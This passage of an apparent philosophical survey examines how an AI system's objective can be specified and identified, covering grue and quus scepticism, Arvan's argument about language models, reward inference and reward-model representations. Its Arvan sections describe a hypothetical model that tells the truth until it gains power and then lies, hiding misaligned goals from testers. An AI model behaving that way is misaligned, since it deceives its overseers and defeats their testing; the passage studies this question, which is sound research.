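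Decision theorists usually treat such reversals as mistakes. José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some are rational, and gives the example of Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, but each description draws attention to different reasons.

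The dispute affects what developers should do with human comparisons. If annotators' choices change with the wording, a preference model trained on them may score two descriptions of the same plan differently. The usual view is that this difference is an error to remove, but on Bermúdez's view it may reflect a real conflict of values. Developers cannot tell which it is from the scores alone.

### The reasons behind a preference

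Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another. Concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

They propose to model human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant concept, then weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and finally decides. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be able to judge each option on freedom and on security but still find neither better overall. A record of the final choice would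 omit both judgements and the fact that the person could not rank the options.

Much of this argument concerns prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing why people prefer some options, we are unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. This is a good reason to look beyond observed choices, but it does not show that objectives can differ when they never disagree. If different reasons lead to different choices somewhere, a complete list of preferences over all possible options would show the difference. As they note, such a list is impractical because it would take an enormous amount of space and give little guidance about choices not on it. Their argument about justification goes further, because even a utility function that makes every trade-off correctly does not explain why those trade-offs are right.

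### How fine the distinctions should be

Two differently worded objectives can be the same objective. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same prickly shrub, so a gardener told to clear the furze has the same task as one told to clear the gorse. Williamson, in the debate with Fine, observes that people accept "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" but reject "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze". Williamson thinks the two sentences have the same meaning, since the words are synonyms, and that people are judging how helpful each sentence would be as an answer. He suspects that many hyperintensional distinctions arise in the same way, when people mistake features of language for features of the world. Fine replies that a pair of words can differ in meaning from another pair even if the individual words do not.

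Anyone who distinguishes objectives by content therefore needs a rule for when two contents are the same. A program that compares a triangle's sides in a different order surely has the same objective, but no agreed rule explains why this change is trivial and the change from sides to angles is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that one standard for how finely to distinguish contents suits every purpose. Quine doubted that we even have a clear account of when two expressions mean the same thing.

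### When the difference matters

The choice of description matters to a designer if it affects anything the system will do. It can do so when new kinds of case arise, as with the rhombuses and the fifth cell, or when something that had always worked develops a fault. In the weather example from Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge that supplies the system's reports jams and always shows "no wind". "Report the wind" and "report the gauge's reading" gave the same answers while the gauge worked, but they give different answers now that it is jammed.

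Two descriptions that fit the same cases can still lead to different choices when nothing available fits exactly. Suppose the collectors can't find a perfect triangle and must take the closest one, choosing between a triangle with sides of 10, 10 and 19 and one with sides of 10, 10 and 4. One collector goes by the ratio of the longest side to the shortest and picks the first triangle. The other goes by the ratio of the largest angle to the smallest and picks the second.

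| Triangle | Longest side ÷ shortest side | Largest angle ÷ smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 19 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The collector who cares about sides takes the first triangle, and the one who cares about angles takes the second. Their graded scores can differ even though their yes-or-no verdicts cannot differ on any triangle. Designers who replace a yes-or-no goal with a score for partial success, which gives a learner more feedback, may therefore have to decide which description they meant.

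The difference doesn't matter in practice when no new kinds of cases can arise, the measurements are exact, the verdicts are only yes or no, and nobody will use the description to explain or extend the goal. For example, a machine that sorts only perfectly cut triangles could measure either sides or angles, and its owner could reasonably choose the cheaper method.

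## The sceptical view that nothing settles which objective a system has

Suppose someone who has collected only equilateral triangles starts collecting rectangles and claims to be following the same rule as before. Sceptics argue that nothing in the collection so far shows otherwise. Some conclude that we cannot know which objective a person or machine has, while others conclude, more strongly, that there is no fact to know. Most sceptical arguments support only the weaker conclusion, that we cannot know.

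### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Chow's *Goodman's original definition of grue* quotes the book's definition, in which grue "applies to all things examined before t just in case they are green" and to anything else if and only if it is blue, where t is some future time. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

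In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked how past regularities could justify any prediction. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* explains that Goodman asked a different question, namely why we accept "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture and dismiss "all emeralds are grue" when the data support both. We can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of green would mention a time.

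Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes, and not necessarily as Wittgenstein's own view. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All of those sums fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

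x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 70 for 40 and 30. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 but quus gives 5, because quus gives the sum only when both numbers are less than 57. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that the person's "+" sign meant plus all along. The person had never considered this sum and had "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function", as Kripke puts it in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. Recalling a general instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't help. The person has counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions. It therefore applies to any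 objective that designers put into words.

| Usual description | Rival that fits every case so far | Case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are green | Emeralds are grue | An emerald first examined after t |
| "+" means plus | "+" means quus | 68 + 57 |
| The model's objective is to tell the truth | Its objective is to tell the truth until some condition holds | A question that someone asks after the condition holds |

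### Arvan's argument about language models

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, used these puzzles in a paper in *AI & Society* to argue that nobody can reliably align a language model with human values. In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a function under which the model tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. Both functions fit all the data from before that date.

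The argument has four premises:

1. People can give a language model a practically unlimited range of prompts and put it in a practically unlimited range of situations, so it could have learned any of a practically unlimited number of functions.
2. Researchers can observe its behaviour and internal workings in only a tiny share of those situations. For example, no safety test has shown what a model does when it really has power over humanity.
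3. Whatever researchers observe, infinitely many misaligned functions fit the observations as well as an aligned one does.
4. If two functions fit the observations equally well, the observations give no reason to believe in one and not the other.

Arvan concludes that researchers cannot find out whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which the article does not argue for. The journal paper also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. That requires another assumption, that a type of function is more probable if there are more functions of that type.

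Arvan overstates the number of possible prompts by calling it "uncountably large". A prompt is a string of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so the number is finite. It is still far too large for every prompt to be tested, which is all the argument requires. The example in the article is also out of date. No AI system gained power over humanity on 1 January 2026, so the condition can never be met, and the two functions now agree on every case that can still arise. Choosing a later date would restore the argument.

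### The interpretation problem

Objectives written in words pose a related problem. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, including valid ones we would not approve of. They trace this to Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so a second rule added to explain the first would need interpreting too. For example, a machine with the goal of making people happy might treat smiles as a sign of happiness and paralyse everyone's face into a grin. Badea and Artus add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so a chess program can misinterpret its goal without hurting anyone.

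Badea and Artus take their main example from American football, where players once linked arms in a V shape and charged down the field in front of the ball carrier. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and dull, so the sport banned it. Badea and Artus infer that unwritten values such as skill and creativity guide how people apply the rules. Adding a rule such as "interpret the rules artistically" would not help, because players could interpret that in many ways too.

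The flying wedge is weaker evidence for Badea and Artus's thesis than the smiling machine. Everyone agreed on what the rules of football meant, but the rules allowed play that people did not want. This is ordinary reward misspecification, and one more rule fixed it. Only cases that depend on the meaning of a word like "happiness" or "harm" resemble Kripke's problem. Badea and Artus recommend showing machines how to act instead of telling them, so that they learn the values behind the rules. Demonstrations may work better than rules in practice, but the sceptic's argument still applies to them, because it starts from the fact that any set of examples is finite.

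### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar mathematical result. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both parts.

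Suppose a person in the corridor always walks straight to the coin, whichever end it is at. The natural explanation is that the person plans rationally and wants the coin, so their reward function is R, which rewards reaching it. An anti-rational planner, which always chooses the lowest return, behaves the same way if its reward function is −R. An indifferent planner also behaves this way, because it follows the same policy whatever the reward function is. The table gives the returns for a person who starts in the middle with the coin in cell 5.

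| Course of action | Coin reward R | Reversed reward −R | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Right, left, right, right | 0.729 | −0.729 | 0 |
| Straight left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | Rational: picks the highest return | Anti-rational: picks the lowest return | Indifferent: ignores the reward |
| Choice | Straight right | Straight right | Straight right |

If the coin is in cell 1, all three planners choose to go left. A level with the coin on the left separated the coin reward from the right-cell reward, but no level can separate these three explanations. The difference matters for a machine that is supposed to help the person. The machine should bring the coin closer if the reward function is R and take it away if the function is −R. If the function is 0, nothing the machine does will matter.

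Without any assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. For example, suppose the machine must press one of two buttons, each with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. If it always presses the same button, its regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret could still be 1, and no other policy has a lower worst case.

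Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not settle which reward function they have. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, and simple operations such as "run this planner on this reward function" take 10. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy must then take at least 990 bits, because otherwise running them would give a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent planner with a reward of 0 needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, about 1,010 bits, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few bits, so simplicity cannot be used to choose between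 R and −R.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the indifferent one. A sensible explanation has to record which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would contain many such details. The conjecture is less plausible for the person in the corridor, who makes no mistakes, but the problem of reversed signs still applies to that case.

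People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would also need such assumptions to judge what someone wants.

### Facts that we cannot know and facts that do not exist

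These arguments differ in whether they leave room for a definite objective.

| Argument | What it supports | Does it show that there is no fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman on grue | The data alone do not tell us which pattern to project | No. An emerald examined after t will have a definite colour |
| Kripke on quus | Nothing in a person's past use or mind makes "+" mean plus | Yes, if it succeeds |
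| Arvan on language models | Tests cannot show which function a model has learned | No. Arvan assumes that the model has learned one |
| Badea and Artus on rules | The words of a rule do not determine how to apply it | Not on its own, since the writer may have had a definite intention |
| Armstrong and Mindermann on planners | Behaviour does not reveal the reward function, even if we also prefer simple explanations | No. Other evidence might reveal it |

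Only Kripke's argument directly supports the view that nothing settles which objective a system has. Barman, Naim and Asher apply it to language models and consider several replies in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026).

One reply is that the person may already have been disposed to answer "125", even if they had never added 68 and 57. Barman and colleagues object that we still need to know whether the person has a "plus" disposition or a "quus" one. That objection is about what we can know, so it doesn't show that there is no fact about which disposition the person has. This is clearer for a trained network, because its weights and the program that runs them determine the probability of every output for every prompt it can accept, including prompts nobody has tried. There is therefore a fact about whether it would answer "5".

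The weights do not determine which answers are *mistakes*. A network that answers "5" to 68 + 57 might be computing quus correctly or computing plus badly. Similarly, a model that lies in one strange case might be failing at the objective of telling the truth, or succeeding at an objective that makes an exception for that case. Kripke's argument therefore threatens claims about what a network is trying to do more than predictions of what it will do. Developers who want to prevent harm mostly need the predictions. To decide how to correct the network, they also need to know whether an answer was a mistake, since fixing a mistake may take different training from removing an unwanted objective.

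Kripke's own solution was that a speaker's answer is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction, even though no fact inside the speaker makes it so. Wright (1984) replies that the community does no better than the individual at securing objective meaning. The community has also added only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask whether it means plus or quus. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark for language models only records past judgements about fixed cases, whereas other speakers continue to correct a person. Developers who monitor and retrain a model come closer to this practice. Such correction can establish that a lie was a mistake, but only after the model has told it.

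### Whether equal fit means equal support

The arguments that we cannot know which objective a system has depend on the assumption that when two objectives fit the data equally well, we have no reason to prefer either. If that were true, we would also know nothing about human aims. If a friend has kept her promises for twenty years, "she keeps her promises" and "she keeps her promises until 2030" fit her record equally well, so we would have no reason to expect her to keep them after 2030. By the same reasoning, we would have no reason to expect bread to nourish us tomorrow.

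The reasoning would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. Arvan proposes that society should control AI as it controls people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. If we rely on deterrence, we assume that what deterred an agent before will deter it again, but the hypothesis that it will be deterred only until 2030 fits the record just as well. Arvan could reasonably reply that we know a lot about people in general and much less about language models. But Arvan would then have to give up the claim of impossibility, because the difficulty would come from a lack of background knowledge that research might supply.

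The number of rival functions doesn't determine their probability either. Suppose that before any testing, we give a probability of 1/2 to "the model always tells the truth", 1/4 to "it starts lying on day 1", 1/8 to "it starts lying on day 2", and so on, halving each time. After ten truthful days, infinitely many of these rivals still fit the data, but their total probability has fallen to about 0.1% because the tests ruled out the first ten. The tests didn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining hypotheses, so "always truthful" is 2,048 times as probable as "lies from day 11" both before and after them. If we had instead given a probability of 10% to "lies once it has power", no number of tests on models without power would have lowered that figure.

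The answer then depends entirely on the initial probabilities. Arvan's case is better than Goodman's here, because an emerald has no reason to change colour at time t, while a misaligned model would, as Arvan notes, have a reason to hide its goals until it could no longer be stopped. "Tell the truth until I have power" therefore deserves more weight than "tell the truth until a date that means nothing to the model". But this is a claim about how goal-directed agents behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

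### Norton on the symmetry of green and grue

Goodman's symmetry seems to block any appeal to background facts, since a speaker of the grue language could restate each of them. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry defeats itself. If some fact breaks the symmetry, we can use that fact to choose. For example, gems of the same type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not properties like grue. If no fact breaks it, we have good reason to think the two descriptions describe the same world in different words.

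To illustrate the second possibility, Norton imagines that all lengths and times double overnight while all masses halve. This leaves every law of physics unchanged except those of gravity, which Norton sets aside. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But every clock and prism has changed to match, so no experiment could detect the difference. Norton thinks this is the old world described in new units, and that a good theory of induction should treat the two descriptions alike.

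The same choice arises for objectives. If "lies after t" is only a new name for what we call telling the truth, nobody will be deceived and the rival objective is harmless. If people will be deceived, the two objectives really differ, and other facts may bear on which one a model has. For example, a model that changes its behaviour on a certain date needs some way to detect the date, which a model that always tells the truth does not need.

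Reversing the reward function can also be a harmless change of notation, though this is less obvious. Engineers often describe a task as a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and nobody thinks this changes the objective. Similarly, an anti-rational planner that minimises −R can have the same objective as a rational planner that maximises R. The danger arises when someone takes −R from this pair and gives it to a machine that maximises its reward. What the person says about the coin, or how they react when they get it, could show which sign to use, although interpreting such evidence also requires assumptions.

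Norton does not claim to have solved Hume's problem. We know only through further inductions in gemology and chemistry that gems of one type share a colour, and those inductions depend on other facts in turn. We have fewer such facts about a new kind of system.

### Simplicity and the choice of language

Another way to set the initial probabilities is by simplicity, for example by halving an objective's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. "Tell the truth until the condition holds" is longer than "tell the truth" because it adds a condition. A detailed condition can make an objective much less probable, while a reversed sign adds very little length.

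But a hypothesis's length depends on the language used to state it. Scorzato shows that any theory, however strange, can be stated as one short hypothesis, Ξ = 0, by defining a new symbol Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's hypotheses are true. A designer could likewise invent a one-letter word for "tell the truth until the condition holds".

Scorzato's solution is to require a theory to list quantities that we can measure directly and use to define everything else we measure. Each direct measurement must give one central value with one connected range of error. A thermometer reading of 20 ± 1°C meets this requirement, but "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C" does not. Scorzato argues that no real modern theory could meet it with Ξ as its only measured quantity, and that grue fails it too. The shortest version of a theory that meets the requirement is then usually no longer trivial.

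This explains why scientists reject grue, but it doesn't prove that the simpler theory is more likely to be true. Scorzato says a solution to Goodman's riddle should not try to prove this. It is also unclear how to apply the requirement to a model's objective, because we can measure a model's outputs directly but not its objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also depends on an assumption about language. In a language that abbreviates the sensible explanation of human behaviour to "0", that explanation is the simplest and the result fails. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Anyone who accepts this restriction has little reason to object when others use an ordinary language to argue that truthfulness is simpler than truthfulness with an exception. For trained networks, researchers can also measure which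 functions training favours. This is more direct than asking which objective has the shortest description.

### A test of language models based on Kripke's challenge

Barman and colleagues also turned the plus and quus problem into an experiment. They argue that a high score on a fixed set of questions cannot show that a model has learned a rule, so tests should check whether the model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get harder.

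One study paired each of 214 school mathematics problems with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the variant, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. Ten models had to solve the variant directly, write a general formula for the original problem, and then apply their own formula to the variant. The formula for the egg problem is (a − b − c)d.

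| Model | Solved the variant directly | Solved it with their own formula | Solved it with their own formula, most extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models solved the variants directly almost equally well, but the larger one was much better at using its own formula. Writing the formula was not the main difficulty. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the most extreme ones.

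In another test, the researchers gave the models a step-by-step rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Even at 5 digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums had correct steps.

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to form and apply general rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The results also cannot refute Kripke's sceptic. A model with a perfect score up to 35 digits could still follow a quus-like rule that changes at 36 digits, and a model that fails at 35 digits may be adding but making slips, as most people would without paper. The missing steps are more informative, because they show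 that a model can give the right answer without carrying out the procedure it was told to use. Marking only the answers would not have revealed this.

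## Whether the representation can express the difference

Sometimes a system's inputs leave out whatever separates two objectives. No amount of data can then teach it the difference, so asking which one it has learned wrongly assumes that it could have learned either.

### A corridor without the coin

Suppose the corridor's designer records the agent's cell in the state but not the coin's. A reward function can then give 1 for a step into cell 5 or cell 1, but not for a step into whichever cell holds the coin, so it cannot express the objective "reach the coin".

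This is not visible during training. The coin is always in cell 5, so a reward for entering that cell equals the intended reward at every step, and the trained agent collects every coin.

Adding levels with the coin in cell 1 would reveal the fault but not fix it. If the coin is in cell 1 on half the levels and in cell 5 on the rest, the step from cell 4 to cell 5 should earn 1 on some levels and 0 on others, but the designer can assign it only one number. The closest fit is 0.5 for entering either end. An agent that knows only its own cell finds the coin half the time, for an average return of 0.45 instead of 0.9.

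The reward function and the agent can also have different inputs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who may know every detail of an environment, and an agent, Bob, who has to learn from a more limited view. If Alice's reward function tracks the coin but Bob's policy receives only his cell, Bob still averages 0.45 even though Alice has specified the right objective.

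### Types of reward function

What a reward function can express also depends on how much of the agent's path it takes as input. Suppose an agent can enter a red room or a blue room through a door, or press a button that sends it to one of the two at random.

| The reward depends on | An objective that becomes expressible |
|---|---|
| The state | Being in the red room |
| The state and action | Pressing the button, whatever happens next |
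| The state, action and next state | Reaching the red room by the button but not by the door |
| The whole history | Reaching the red room after visiting the blue one |

A designer can often use a simpler type of reward function by adding detail to the state, such as "in the red room, having come by the button". Skalse and colleagues therefore call the choice of type "usually a formality" when someone is modelling a task. They warn that it matters more when a learner infers rewards from data, because the data may not record the extra detail. Limiting the learner to rewards that depend only on states and actions then amounts to assuming that the next state doesn't affect the person's reward.

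This assumption reduces ambiguity, but it can mislead. If the red room is worth 4 and the blue room −2, as before, and each is equally likely, a learner limited to states and actions finds exactly one reward for pressing the button, 1. If the chance of the red room rises to 90%, the true average becomes 3.4, but the learner still predicts 1. A learner that allowed for next states would have found many reward functions that fit the data, which is a more accurate result.

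### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues asked which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward, which ignores earlier history. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

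In a smaller example, a watchman visits two rooms in turn and should light the lamp in exactly one of them. The state records only which room he is in. Let a and b be the total discounted rewards for lighting the lamp and leaving it dark in room 1, and c and d the corresponding totals for room 2.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Light room 1 only | Yes | a + d |
| Light room 2 only | Yes | b + c |
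| Light both rooms | No | a + c |
| Light neither room | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. If the state also recorded whether the other lamp was lit, a reward function could express the task. A reward function could also express the grid task if the state recorded the agent's last move.

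Some tasks can be expressed only if acceptable policies are allowed to have different returns. Suppose the watchman only has to avoid lighting both lamps. A reward of −1 for each lighting gives the three acceptable policies higher returns than the unacceptable one, but the three returns are not all equal. If the designer requires them to be equal, then a = b and c = d, so lighting both lamps has the same return too.

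These failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A designer who can list the states and transition probabilities can check in advance with the paper's efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

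Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three kinds of task that a Markov reward usually cannot express. One is balancing several goals. A single Markov reward can rank policies by a weighted sum of the goals, but usually not by the least satisfied goal, because the best next step may then depend on which goal has been least satisfied so far. Another is avoiding risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. To express this preference, the designer would have to rescale returns so that 11 counts for less than twice as much as 5. Skalse and Abate rule out such a rescaling when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, by proving that any two reward functions that rank all trajectories alike then differ in their returns only by positive scaling and a constant.

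The remaining kind concerns what the agent *could* do, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start". If the agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor and a one-way gate lets it into cell 4 but not back, a penalty for entering cell 4 expresses the instruction. In another corridor, the one-way gate leads from cell 3 into cell 2 instead. The same reward function then penalises the agent for entering cell 4, which is now safe, but not for entering cell 2, from which it cannot return.

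Skalse and Abate prove that if an instruction really depends on what is possible, some ordinary reward function matches it in any one environment, but no single function matches it in all of them. If two objectives are the same only when they agree in every environment, then every reward function the designer could write is a different objective from the intended one, even if it ranks all policies correctly in training.

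### Equal embeddings and equal scores

A preference model usually computes its score in two steps, r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)). The function φ turns a prompt and response into an embedding, and g turns the embedding into a score. If two responses to a prompt have the same embedding, they get the same score. The model then predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred, no matter how many comparisons favor one of them.

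Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer embedding can also expose disagreements that no score can fit. Their example uses the same kind of cycle as before, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each two-thirds of the time. Two features describe each response, with y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1).

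With only the first feature, y₁ and y₃ look identical, so the model has to predict 50% where the true figure is 67%. With both features, the model can give each response its own score, but it still fails. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 2/3 requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For any scores at all, however,

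(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

Dong and colleagues use this contrast to split a model's excess loss, which is its training loss beyond that of a perfect predictor. Let p be the true probability that annotators prefer one response to another, let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs with the same embeddings, and let q be the model's prediction. Then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ q),

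where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second probability stands in for the first. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the scores do not fit.

The table applies this formula, with the best possible scores, to the example and to a consistent set of preferences in which y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃ two-thirds of the time, and y₁ beats y₃ four-fifths of the time.

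| Preferences | Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Cycle | Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Consistent | First only | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Consistent | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second feature removes the embedding loss when the preferences are consistent, but only turns it into agreement cost when they form a cycle. The total cost doesn't rise in either case. More generally, a finer embedding that keeps all the information in a coarser one can't raise the lowest possible total cost, because every score function that worked with the coarse embedding is still available.

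Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on joke ratings (the Jester dataset), sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), using embeddings from pretrained language models. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each larger embedding kept all the information in the smaller ones, the rise in the total beyond that size must have come from scores that fell short of the best available. Developers could still meet this problem, since real training rarely finds the best scores, but it comes from the fitting rather than the richer embedding.

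### Pooled annotators and hidden context

A cycle can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, which gives the preferences in the example.

The model's input leaves out who made each choice, just as the corridor's state left out the coin. A more detailed embedding of the responses cannot add that information. A model that also received the annotator's identity could fit all three rankings, but developers who want one score for everybody would still have to decide how to combine the rankings.

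Researchers had earlier studied this problem as hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning*, a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that Dong and colleagues describe, showed that standard training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, so the model gives B the higher score. Without C, A would score higher.

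The 2024 paper also showed that the result can differ sharply from a ranking by average utility. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer A to B and 40% strongly prefer B, B may have the higher average utility, but A wins 60% of the comparisons if annotators always choose the response they like better. Comparisons that record only the winner cannot show whether a developer intended to satisfy the most people or to produce the most satisfaction.

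### Separating relevant factors from spurious ones

An embedding can also contain information that shouldn't affect the reward. Preferred answers may tend to be longer or to open with a polite phrase, and a preference model may learn to reward these features for their own sake. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the embedding into two codes to prevent this. One code, with 128 numbers, is meant to hold the factors that determine the reward, and the scoring layer receives only this code. The other, with 512 numbers, is meant to hold spurious factors such as length. During training, an extra layer learns to predict people's preferences from the spurious code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Another layer reconstructs the original embedding from both codes, so the encoder can't just discard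 information, and a penalty limits how much each code holds.

In one experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. In another experiment, they changed only the final answer in solutions to math problems.

| Test | Standard model | Model with two codes |
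|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dialogue, without the added phrase | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on dialogue, with the added phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Score falls when a right answer becomes wrong | 65.0% | 86.1% |
| Score rises when a wrong answer becomes right | 63.7% | 86.6% |

These are large improvements, but the training method does not fully explain them. The phrase predicts preferences well in the altered training data, where "choose the answer with the phrase" is right for 64% of pairs, wrong for only 4%, and does not decide the rest. Training removes predictive information from the spurious code, which should push the phrase towards the code that sets the score. The limit on that code works against this, but it penalises useful and spurious information alike, and nothing in the training objective marks the phrase as spurious.

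Yang and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem, which gives conditions under which a learned code must capture the relevant factors. It assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, that the reward depends on the relevant factors in the same way in all of them, and that the embedding preserves both kinds of factor. Three further conditions apply:

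- The environments vary enough that any group of cases defined partly by spurious factors is more common in some environments than in others.
- The learned code has the same distribution in every environment.
- The relevant factors contain nothing beyond what is needed to predict the reward, and the learned code is also enough to predict it.

If the code depended on a spurious factor, its distribution would change between environments, which would violate the second condition. If it merged two values of the relevant factors and still predicted the reward, those factors would contain unnecessary information, which would violate the third. The code must therefore carry the same information as the relevant factors, though perhaps in a different form.

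The proof is sound, but the training method does not enforce its conditions. The training loss never refers to environments, so it does not require the code to have the same distribution in each. In the corridor, only levels with the coin in cell 1 could provide the necessary variation.

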